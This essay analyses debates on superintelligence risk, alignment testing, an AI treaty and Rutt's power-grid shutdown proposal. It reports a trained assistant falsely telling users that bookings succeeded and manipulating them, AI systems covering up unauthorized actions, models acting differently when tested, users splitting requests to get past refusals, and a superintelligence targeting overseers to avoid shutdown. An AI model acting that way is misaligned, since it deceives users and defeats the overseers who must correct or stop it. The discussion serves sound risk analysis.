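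But readable code doesn't guarantee that the model inside will do what the code asks. In one setting that Williams and colleagues built, a booking assistant's booking tool always failed. The task was clear, and a developer could have seen the error in the records, but the user could not see it and tended to give a bad rating when the assistant admitted it. After training, the model often told users that the booking had gone through, or tried to talk them out of the trip. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Orchestration as Rutt describes it has a further weakness. He mentioned that AIs already write a lot of this code, so although people can still read it, they have to take the trouble to do so.

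### Alignment by a lesser AI

Soares had used AlphaFold's success at protein folding to show how badly people can misjudge which problems will be hard for AI. Rutt used the same example to suggest that if something so far short of superintelligence could solve protein folding, something "way less than an ASI" might also solve alignment before a superintelligence arrives. He noted that this is more or less OpenAI's plan.

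Soares said the main difference between protein folding and alignment is that people can check answers about protein folding. With a lot of effort, scientists can find out how a given protein folds, so they can train an AI on a million proteins whose shapes they know and have it predict the next one. Nobody has even one solution to the alignment problem. To find one, an AI would have to learn deep skills on easier problems and apply them to something quite new, and nobody could be sure it was applying them for human ends.

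He also doubted that developers would get a useful answer by asking an AI how to align a superintelligence. An honest AI might say that it has no idea either, and training it to answer anyway would mostly train it to be wrong. An AI good enough to succeed where people have failed since the 1950s would spend its time thinking about the goals of AIs, which would make it more likely to notice that its own differ from ours.

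Rutt called this last step "a little bit of sleight of hand" because Soares had assumed that a fairly limited system, built to work on alignment, would realize that it had its own interests and side with some other system against its makers. Soares answered that he was not imagining anything like today's LLMs. He thinks drives become more coherent as systems become more capable, so an AI able to solve alignment would probably also be able to see that, by its own standards, it shouldn't solve it. Rutt suggested setting the word "preferences" aside for the moment.

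Rutt and Soares's disagreement depends on whether an AI that can do excellent research must also want things, a question they never really examined. If Soares is right that it must, an AI research helper is dangerous by the time it is useful. If Rutt is right, there may be a period in which AIs can do excellent research without wanting any particular result.

The point about checking is the better objection to Rutt's analogy, and it doesn't depend on who is right about wanting. But it applies less to some parts of alignment than to others. Researchers can deliberately train a bad habit into a model and, because they know the answer, check whether an investigator finds it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that looking at neurons helps with this kind of audit. An AI could practice on thousands of such cases, much as AlphaFold did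 on proteins. But nobody knows whether planted habits resemble those a superintelligence would develop by itself. Using one AI to correct another can also go wrong. When Williams and colleagues used an LLM judge to remove problematic conversations from a model's training data, it helped somewhat, but the model sometimes learned subtler ways to manipulate people.

### Rice's theorem and the bridge

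Landry thinks checking is impossible in principle. He relies largely on Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s. It shows that if some programs have a behavioral property and others lack it, no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has it.

No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever do harm. Given such a checker and a program P, one could seal P off so that it can do no damage while it runs, then write a new program that runs P and does something harmful if P ever finishes. The new program would do harm only if P finishes, so checking it for harm would show whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

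Rutt at first accepted Landry's use of the theorem "without any problem." In their second conversation, on The Jim Rutt Show, he objected that alignment should be treated as an engineering problem, like building a bridge, with no need for mathematical certainty. He had learned in a few civil engineering courses that nobody can guarantee a bridge won't fall down. It probably wouldn't survive a magnitude 11 earthquake directly underneath it or a 500-mile-an-hour wind, but engineers reduce the risk until the bridge is safe enough to use.

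Landry replied that engineers can predict how a bridge will behave because they have equations for its stresses, and refining their calculations brings the answers closer to the truth. He said there is no comparable method for AI. In his view, Rice's theorem means that nobody can establish in general that a system will be even 10 percent aligned for even 10 minutes.

That goes well beyond the theorem, which rules out a single checker that works for every possible program. Developers need to check one program at a time, and they can choose programs that are easier to check. A checker can also answer "don't know" in the hard cases. The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from estimating how often a program fails.

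Rice's theorem doesn't directly apply to a plain LLM that takes in a limited amount of text and produces a limited answer. Such a system has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle somebody could test them all. In practice there are far too many. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, there are 10<sup>5000</sup> possible inputs of only 1,000 pieces. But this problem of size is unrelated to Rice's theorem. Landry's claim that people lack a good model of what an AI will do is stronger, but it concerns present knowledge, which better interpretability could change.

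Rutt suggested getting around the lack of a model by sending an LLM a million test prompts and studying the statistics. If a million randomly chosen prompts produce no failures, a tester can be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below three in a million. That would be excellent for most products, but a system that handles a billion requests a day could still fail 3,000 times a day, and Yudkowsky thinks a single failure by a superintelligence might kill everyone.

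The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble real use. Landry basically agreed with the idea of testing but pointed out that an AI's outputs change the world it operates in. For example, people post its writing on the web, and the next model trains on it. The manipulative chatbot therapist is a more immediate problem, because a tester who never pretended to be gullible could easily have missed what it did to the other 2 percent.

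A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. OpenAI acknowledges that such detection has already affected alignment test results for current models. A bridge behaves the same whether or not it is being inspected, so Rutt's comparison works better for the LLMs he was discussing in 2023 than for the superintelligence that worries Yudkowsky.

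## The risks Rutt ranks higher, and his objection to a ban

Rutt has always considered some other dangers from AI more urgent than a runaway superintelligence. Those dangers are part of why he opposes the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want.

### A growing list

In April 2023, on The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt sorted the dangers into three "clumps" because he thought popular articles were muddling them. One was Yudkowskian risk. Another was people doing bad things with narrow AI, which he said would come much earlier. The third was the danger that AI would speed up a civilization already heading for ruin, even if nobody misused it or built a superintelligence.

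By the Clearer Thinking interview released that June, Rutt's list had six risks, and he added a seventh during the interview. On The Jim Rutt Show in March 2024, he told Crowe he would cover eight, then realized near the end that he had added a ninth without renumbering, though only eight are easy to pick out.

| Risk | April 2023 | June 2023 | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improving AI destroys humanity | yes | yes | yes |
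| People misuse narrow AI | yes | yes | yes |
| AI speeds up "Game A" | yes | yes | yes |
| Humans hand over decisions and lose skills | – | yes | yes |
| Computers crowd out living things | – | yes | – |
| People live behind more layers of simulation | – | yes | – |
| One company dominates creative work | – | added on air | – |
| Lost jobs and growing inequality | – | – | yes |
| A "flood of sludge" online | – | – | yes |
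| Epistemic decay | – | – | yes |
| Outdated government | – | – | yes |

People can misuse AI without any new inventions. Rutt's usual example is China, where he thinks the government is building a police state out of cameras, phone tracking and facial recognition. He imagined software sending an officer to harass someone it gave a 25 percent chance of joining a demonstration. He also worries about propaganda that LLMs tailor to individuals, scams such as a video call from a fake finance chief, and chatbots that could help someone splice Ebola into the common cold. He told Crowe that companies try to make their models refuse such requests, but that a user can break the problem into innocent-looking questions and combine the answers.

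"Game A" is Rutt's name for the present social, political and economic order. He belongs to a loose movement that wants to replace it with "Game B," a society that no longer depends on endless growth. He thinks Game A is destroying itself, whether through climate change, a man-made virus, nanotechnology or AI. In March 2024 he guessed that it might have as long as 60 years left, then supposed that AI had cut this to 30 by making everything happen faster. He calculated neither figure. As evidence that AI was speeding things up, he cited new Nvidia chips that came with tools for designing more chips and data centers, and his own experience of writing software at least three times faster with ChatGPT. He had been less gloomy on Clearer Thinking, where he said the same tools would also help people outside the big companies build alternatives.

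Loss of skills is a slower danger. Rutt argued that people who rely on calculators lose the ability to make quick rough estimates as well as to do arithmetic. He suspects that people who let an LLM outline their essays may likewise get worse at thinking through complicated ideas. In 2023 he had credited Landry with a more political version, in which people hand more and more decisions to cheap, competent AIs until they can't make those decisions themselves. Greenberg then described competing AIs gradually taking over society without any sudden takeoff, an idea he attributed to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Rutt agreed that this followed from the same risk. So one of the risks Rutt distinguishes from Yudkowsky's also ends with humans losing control, but more slowly.

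Epistemic decay is the loss of a society's ability to tell what is true. Rutt expects LLMs to hasten it by producing a flood of sludge, junk that people publish to earn a little advertising money or spread a conspiracy theory. Later models then learn from this junk. He cites the COVID pandemic as a precedent, because false claims changed how people think about vaccines. He hopes that personal AI agents will filter what their owners read, much as better spam filters rescued email in the 1990s. But an agent that stands between people and the world is also one of the extra layers of simulation that he listed in 2023 and expected to become a severe problem fairly soon.

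### Soonest, likeliest and worst

When Greenberg asked which of the six worried him most, Rutt would not pick one. A year later, on The Jim Rutt Show, he gave Crowe two answers. He said misuse was "happening right now." He thought epistemic decay was the most likely to do serious harm, and he called its combination with a system of government designed in 1787 "our number one risk to cause a very major screw up."

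Neither answer ranks the risks by severity, and Rutt had acknowledged earlier in the conversation that extinction would be the most severe. When he calls epistemic decay the "number one risk", he means only that it is more likely to cause serious trouble. He also thinks misuse could be severe, and told Soares in 2025 that an engineered disease might end human life before anyone builds a superintelligence.

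Ranking risks by likelihood does not answer an argument about severity. Suppose, for illustration, that epistemic decay has a 60 percent chance of causing a failure that kills one person in a thousand, and superintelligence has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. With a world population of eight billion, the expected toll is 4.8 million deaths from epistemic decay and 80 million from superintelligence. On these figures, epistemic decay would have the higher expected toll only if the chance of extinction from superintelligence were below 0.06 percent, and Rutt has never said it is that low.

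Rutt gave Crowe a better reason for worrying about government first: people who can't govern themselves competently have little hope of dealing with any of the other risks, including the Yudkowskian one. Legislators who embarrassed themselves at hearings about social media would have to judge whether a takeoff will be fast or slow, and whether developers should be free to publish their models. Voters who can't agree on what is true would have trouble recognizing a warning. Bad government therefore makes the Yudkowskian risk worse. Rutt even foresaw a temptation to let AIs write the laws, which he hoped wouldn't be necessary but thought might be. If those AIs had the wrong goals, they would already have power without having to seize it.

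### The multipolar trap

Rutt doubts that governments can stop AI mainly because of the multipolar trap, in which competition forces competitors to do things none of them want. Commercial artists may dislike image generators, for example, but have to use them or lose work to artists who do. Countries arm because their neighbors might, and then the neighbors' neighbors arm too.

In the 2025 interview, Rutt described two such traps, which are connected. In the first, which he called the baby trap, companies race for money. In the second, states race for power. He argued that since Prussia beat France in the war of 1870, better technology and a stronger economy have been good predictors of who wins wars, so governments want their AI companies to move as fast as possible. Rutt had run into the same problem in late 2022 while preparing a presentation about Game B. He concluded that because no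 country can give up rapid growth while it fears attack, the world needs "deep peace," in which war has become unthinkable. He admitted on Clearer Thinking that he did not know how to achieve it.

Soares accepted most of this. He compared the developers to five people roped together on a foggy night, walking toward a cliff at an unknown distance. Every step brings them money and military strength, but if one goes over, they all die. He thought it mattered more that world leaders don't know about the cliff. He said that many people in Washington still think AI is just chatbots, and that leaders who understood the danger would have the power to stop everyone.

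A simple model shows why their understanding matters. Suppose two countries can each race or stop. If only one races, it gains 10 points and its rival loses 10. If both race, neither gains. Each country loses 100 points if humanity goes extinct, and each country that races makes extinction more likely. If each racer adds 5 percentage points to the chance of extinction, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. On average, a country that races gains 5 points instead of 0 if the rival stops, and loses 10 instead of 15 if the rival races. Yet both countries would be better off if both stopped. If each racer adds 25 percentage points, stopping is the better choice whatever the rival does.

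So leaders who came to share Soares's view of the danger might stop even without trusting each other. But their choice also depends on how bad they think falling behind would be. Rutt told Crowe there was some truth in the claim that America is doomed if China reaches superintelligence first. A government that considers defeat nearly as bad as extinction will race at almost any level of risk.

Some leaders have moved well beyond thinking of AI as just chatbots. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. He wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, openness about risks, independent checks and protection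 against misuse. But these measures would not limit how capable an AI anyone may build, and Britain is not one of the two countries leading the AI race.

### From the pause letter to the treaty

Rutt was scornful of an earlier proposal, the March 2023 open letter that asked developers to stop training the most powerful models for six months. On Clearer Thinking he compared it to "a mouse pissing on the blade of a bulldozer." The methods for building an LLM were public, he said, and one person with a cryptocurrency fortune could pay for the computing. He expected to put some of his own money into open-source models. A year later he still leaned toward open source, because he didn't trust small closed organizations such as the Chinese army or, to a lesser extent, the US National Security Agency. He asked governments for more money for research like Yudkowsky's. His preference for open source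 is hard to reconcile with any method of stopping AI, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

The treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose goes much further than a pause. An international body would track specialized AI chips and verify that nobody was using them for forbidden training. Rutt asked whether the book's proposal would limit any one location to eight H100s, which are powerful Nvidia chips, or their equivalent. Soares explained that people could keep up to eight without monitoring, but owners of more would have to show what they were doing with them. Eight cost over $100,000, so the rule wouldn't affect ordinary consumers.

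Later drafts set a slightly higher limit. *Article II* of the book's online draft treaty sets it at 16 H100s, and *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* presents the whole text as an illustration by people who are not policymakers. MIRI's *Summary* of a fuller draft from November 2025 also uses 16, which it prices at roughly $500,000. That draft would forbid any training run of more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. Sixteen H100s would need two years at full theoretical speed to reach that total, so a small unmonitored cluster could not easily break the rule. But about 30 models had already used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations by 2025, starting with GPT-4, so developers would have to return to smaller training runs. The draft also restricts research that would make powerful AI much cheaper to train, and allows military strikes on a rogue project as a last resort.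 The full text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), envisages a delay that could last decades.

Rutt objected that many Americans would see a ban as tyranny. He knows plenty of people with $100,000 worth of guns who don't want the government telling them what they can own. Banning research into systems like OpenCog sounded to him like forbidding people to think. Soares replied that the world already restricts uranium enrichment without the International Atomic Energy Agency oppressing anyone in daily life, since most people aren't trying to enrich uranium. He also recalled the physicist Leo Szilard, who persuaded colleagues to keep a discovery about nuclear chain reactions from the Nazis. Rutt pointed out that the Americans had the bomb within a few years anyway.

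The uranium comparison answers the charge of tyranny well, but the multipolar trap less well. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep the nuclear weapons they already had, whereas this treaty would require those in the lead to step back. Soares's other precedent, the limits on warships after the First World War, is a closer match. The leading naval powers scrapped ships under the 1922 Washington treaty, but Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits soon collapsed.

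### Rutt's verdict

Rutt had thought about the treaty on the morning of the interview and reached the "tentative conclusion that it's a mistake." He said that the two traps make success extremely unlikely, and that a failed campaign would use up the energy of the people the book had awakened. He thought they could instead work on nearer dangers, such as engineered diseases, or on a more acceptable way to control AI. He does not appear to have revised this view publicly since October 2025.

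Soares denied that attention is zero-sum. In his experience, politicians who notice that AI can be powerful start to worry about both misuse and superintelligence. He agreed that people using weaker AI might kill everyone first. He also thought it more honest to ask for a ban and then say what should happen if the world can't have one. Burnham's announcement fits his account. It combined the call for human control with money for cyber defenses, after an attack on a government department that seemed to involve AI. But this is only one example, and even if politicians can worry about both risks, they have limited budgets and legislative time to address them.

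MIRI also argues that the treaty isn't hopeless, because many policies lack political support until a crisis or a change in public opinion suddenly supplies it. Under its plan, the US and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then warn each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits. The early steps would be useful even if the full treaty never came into force, so the effort would not be entirely wasted, as Rutt fears it would be.

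### The priesthood of the power supply

Rutt's alternative is "a priesthood of the power supply." The priests would supervise every facility that can generate a megawatt or more, and the power going into any data center with more than eight H100s. If they believed someone was doing something dangerous, they could use cryptographic codes to cut the connections into the data center. If necessary, they could then shut down electricity across a region or the whole world. Rutt conceded that this would be almost as hard to achieve as an agreement to stop AI research. He still thought it more practical and probably almost as effective, because countries could keep competing in the meantime. Soares thought it even less likely to work.

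The generator threshold is much higher than the one in MIRI's draft. A server with eight H100s draws at most 10.2 kilowatts, according to NVIDIA, so a megawatt could run 98 of them, or 784 chips, if none of the power went to cooling. NVIDIA's *Planning a Data Center Deployment* describes a standard cluster of up to 127 such servers, which would need about 1.3 megawatts. The generator rule therefore starts at roughly the size of a serious AI cluster, but it would still miss a lot of computing. At 40 percent of their theoretical speed, 784 H100s could do 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about a year, ten times the limit in MIRI's draft, using no more power than the smallest generator the priests would supervise. The priests would also have to supervise a single large wind turbine.

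The eight-chip rule would cover that cluster, but the priests could enforce it only if they knew where the chips were. Two servers with 16 H100s need about 20 kilowatts, which a large American house's electrical supply can deliver, so the priests could not reliably find them by looking for heavy power use. They would have to track chips and inspect buildings, much as the treaty's monitors would. Neither rule would catch the low-power symbolic AI that Rutt and Goertzel had imagined. Soares gave that possibility as a reason to restrict research as well as chips.

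The plan also needs its own international agreement. If only American data centers had an off switch, the US would worry about handing the lead to China, and the military trap would return. A worldwide shutdown would require every government to give an outside body power over its hospitals, water supply and army bases, which is a lot more to ask than letting inspectors count chips.

Rutt's plan doesn't require anyone to stop developing AI in advance, but it does require the priests to recognize the danger in time. Nobody can yet inspect a model and confirm that it is safe, and a fast takeoff might give the priests only hours. They could also be fooled, as Rutt fooled people when he was a phone hacker, and a superintelligence trying to avoid being shut down would have good reason to target them first.
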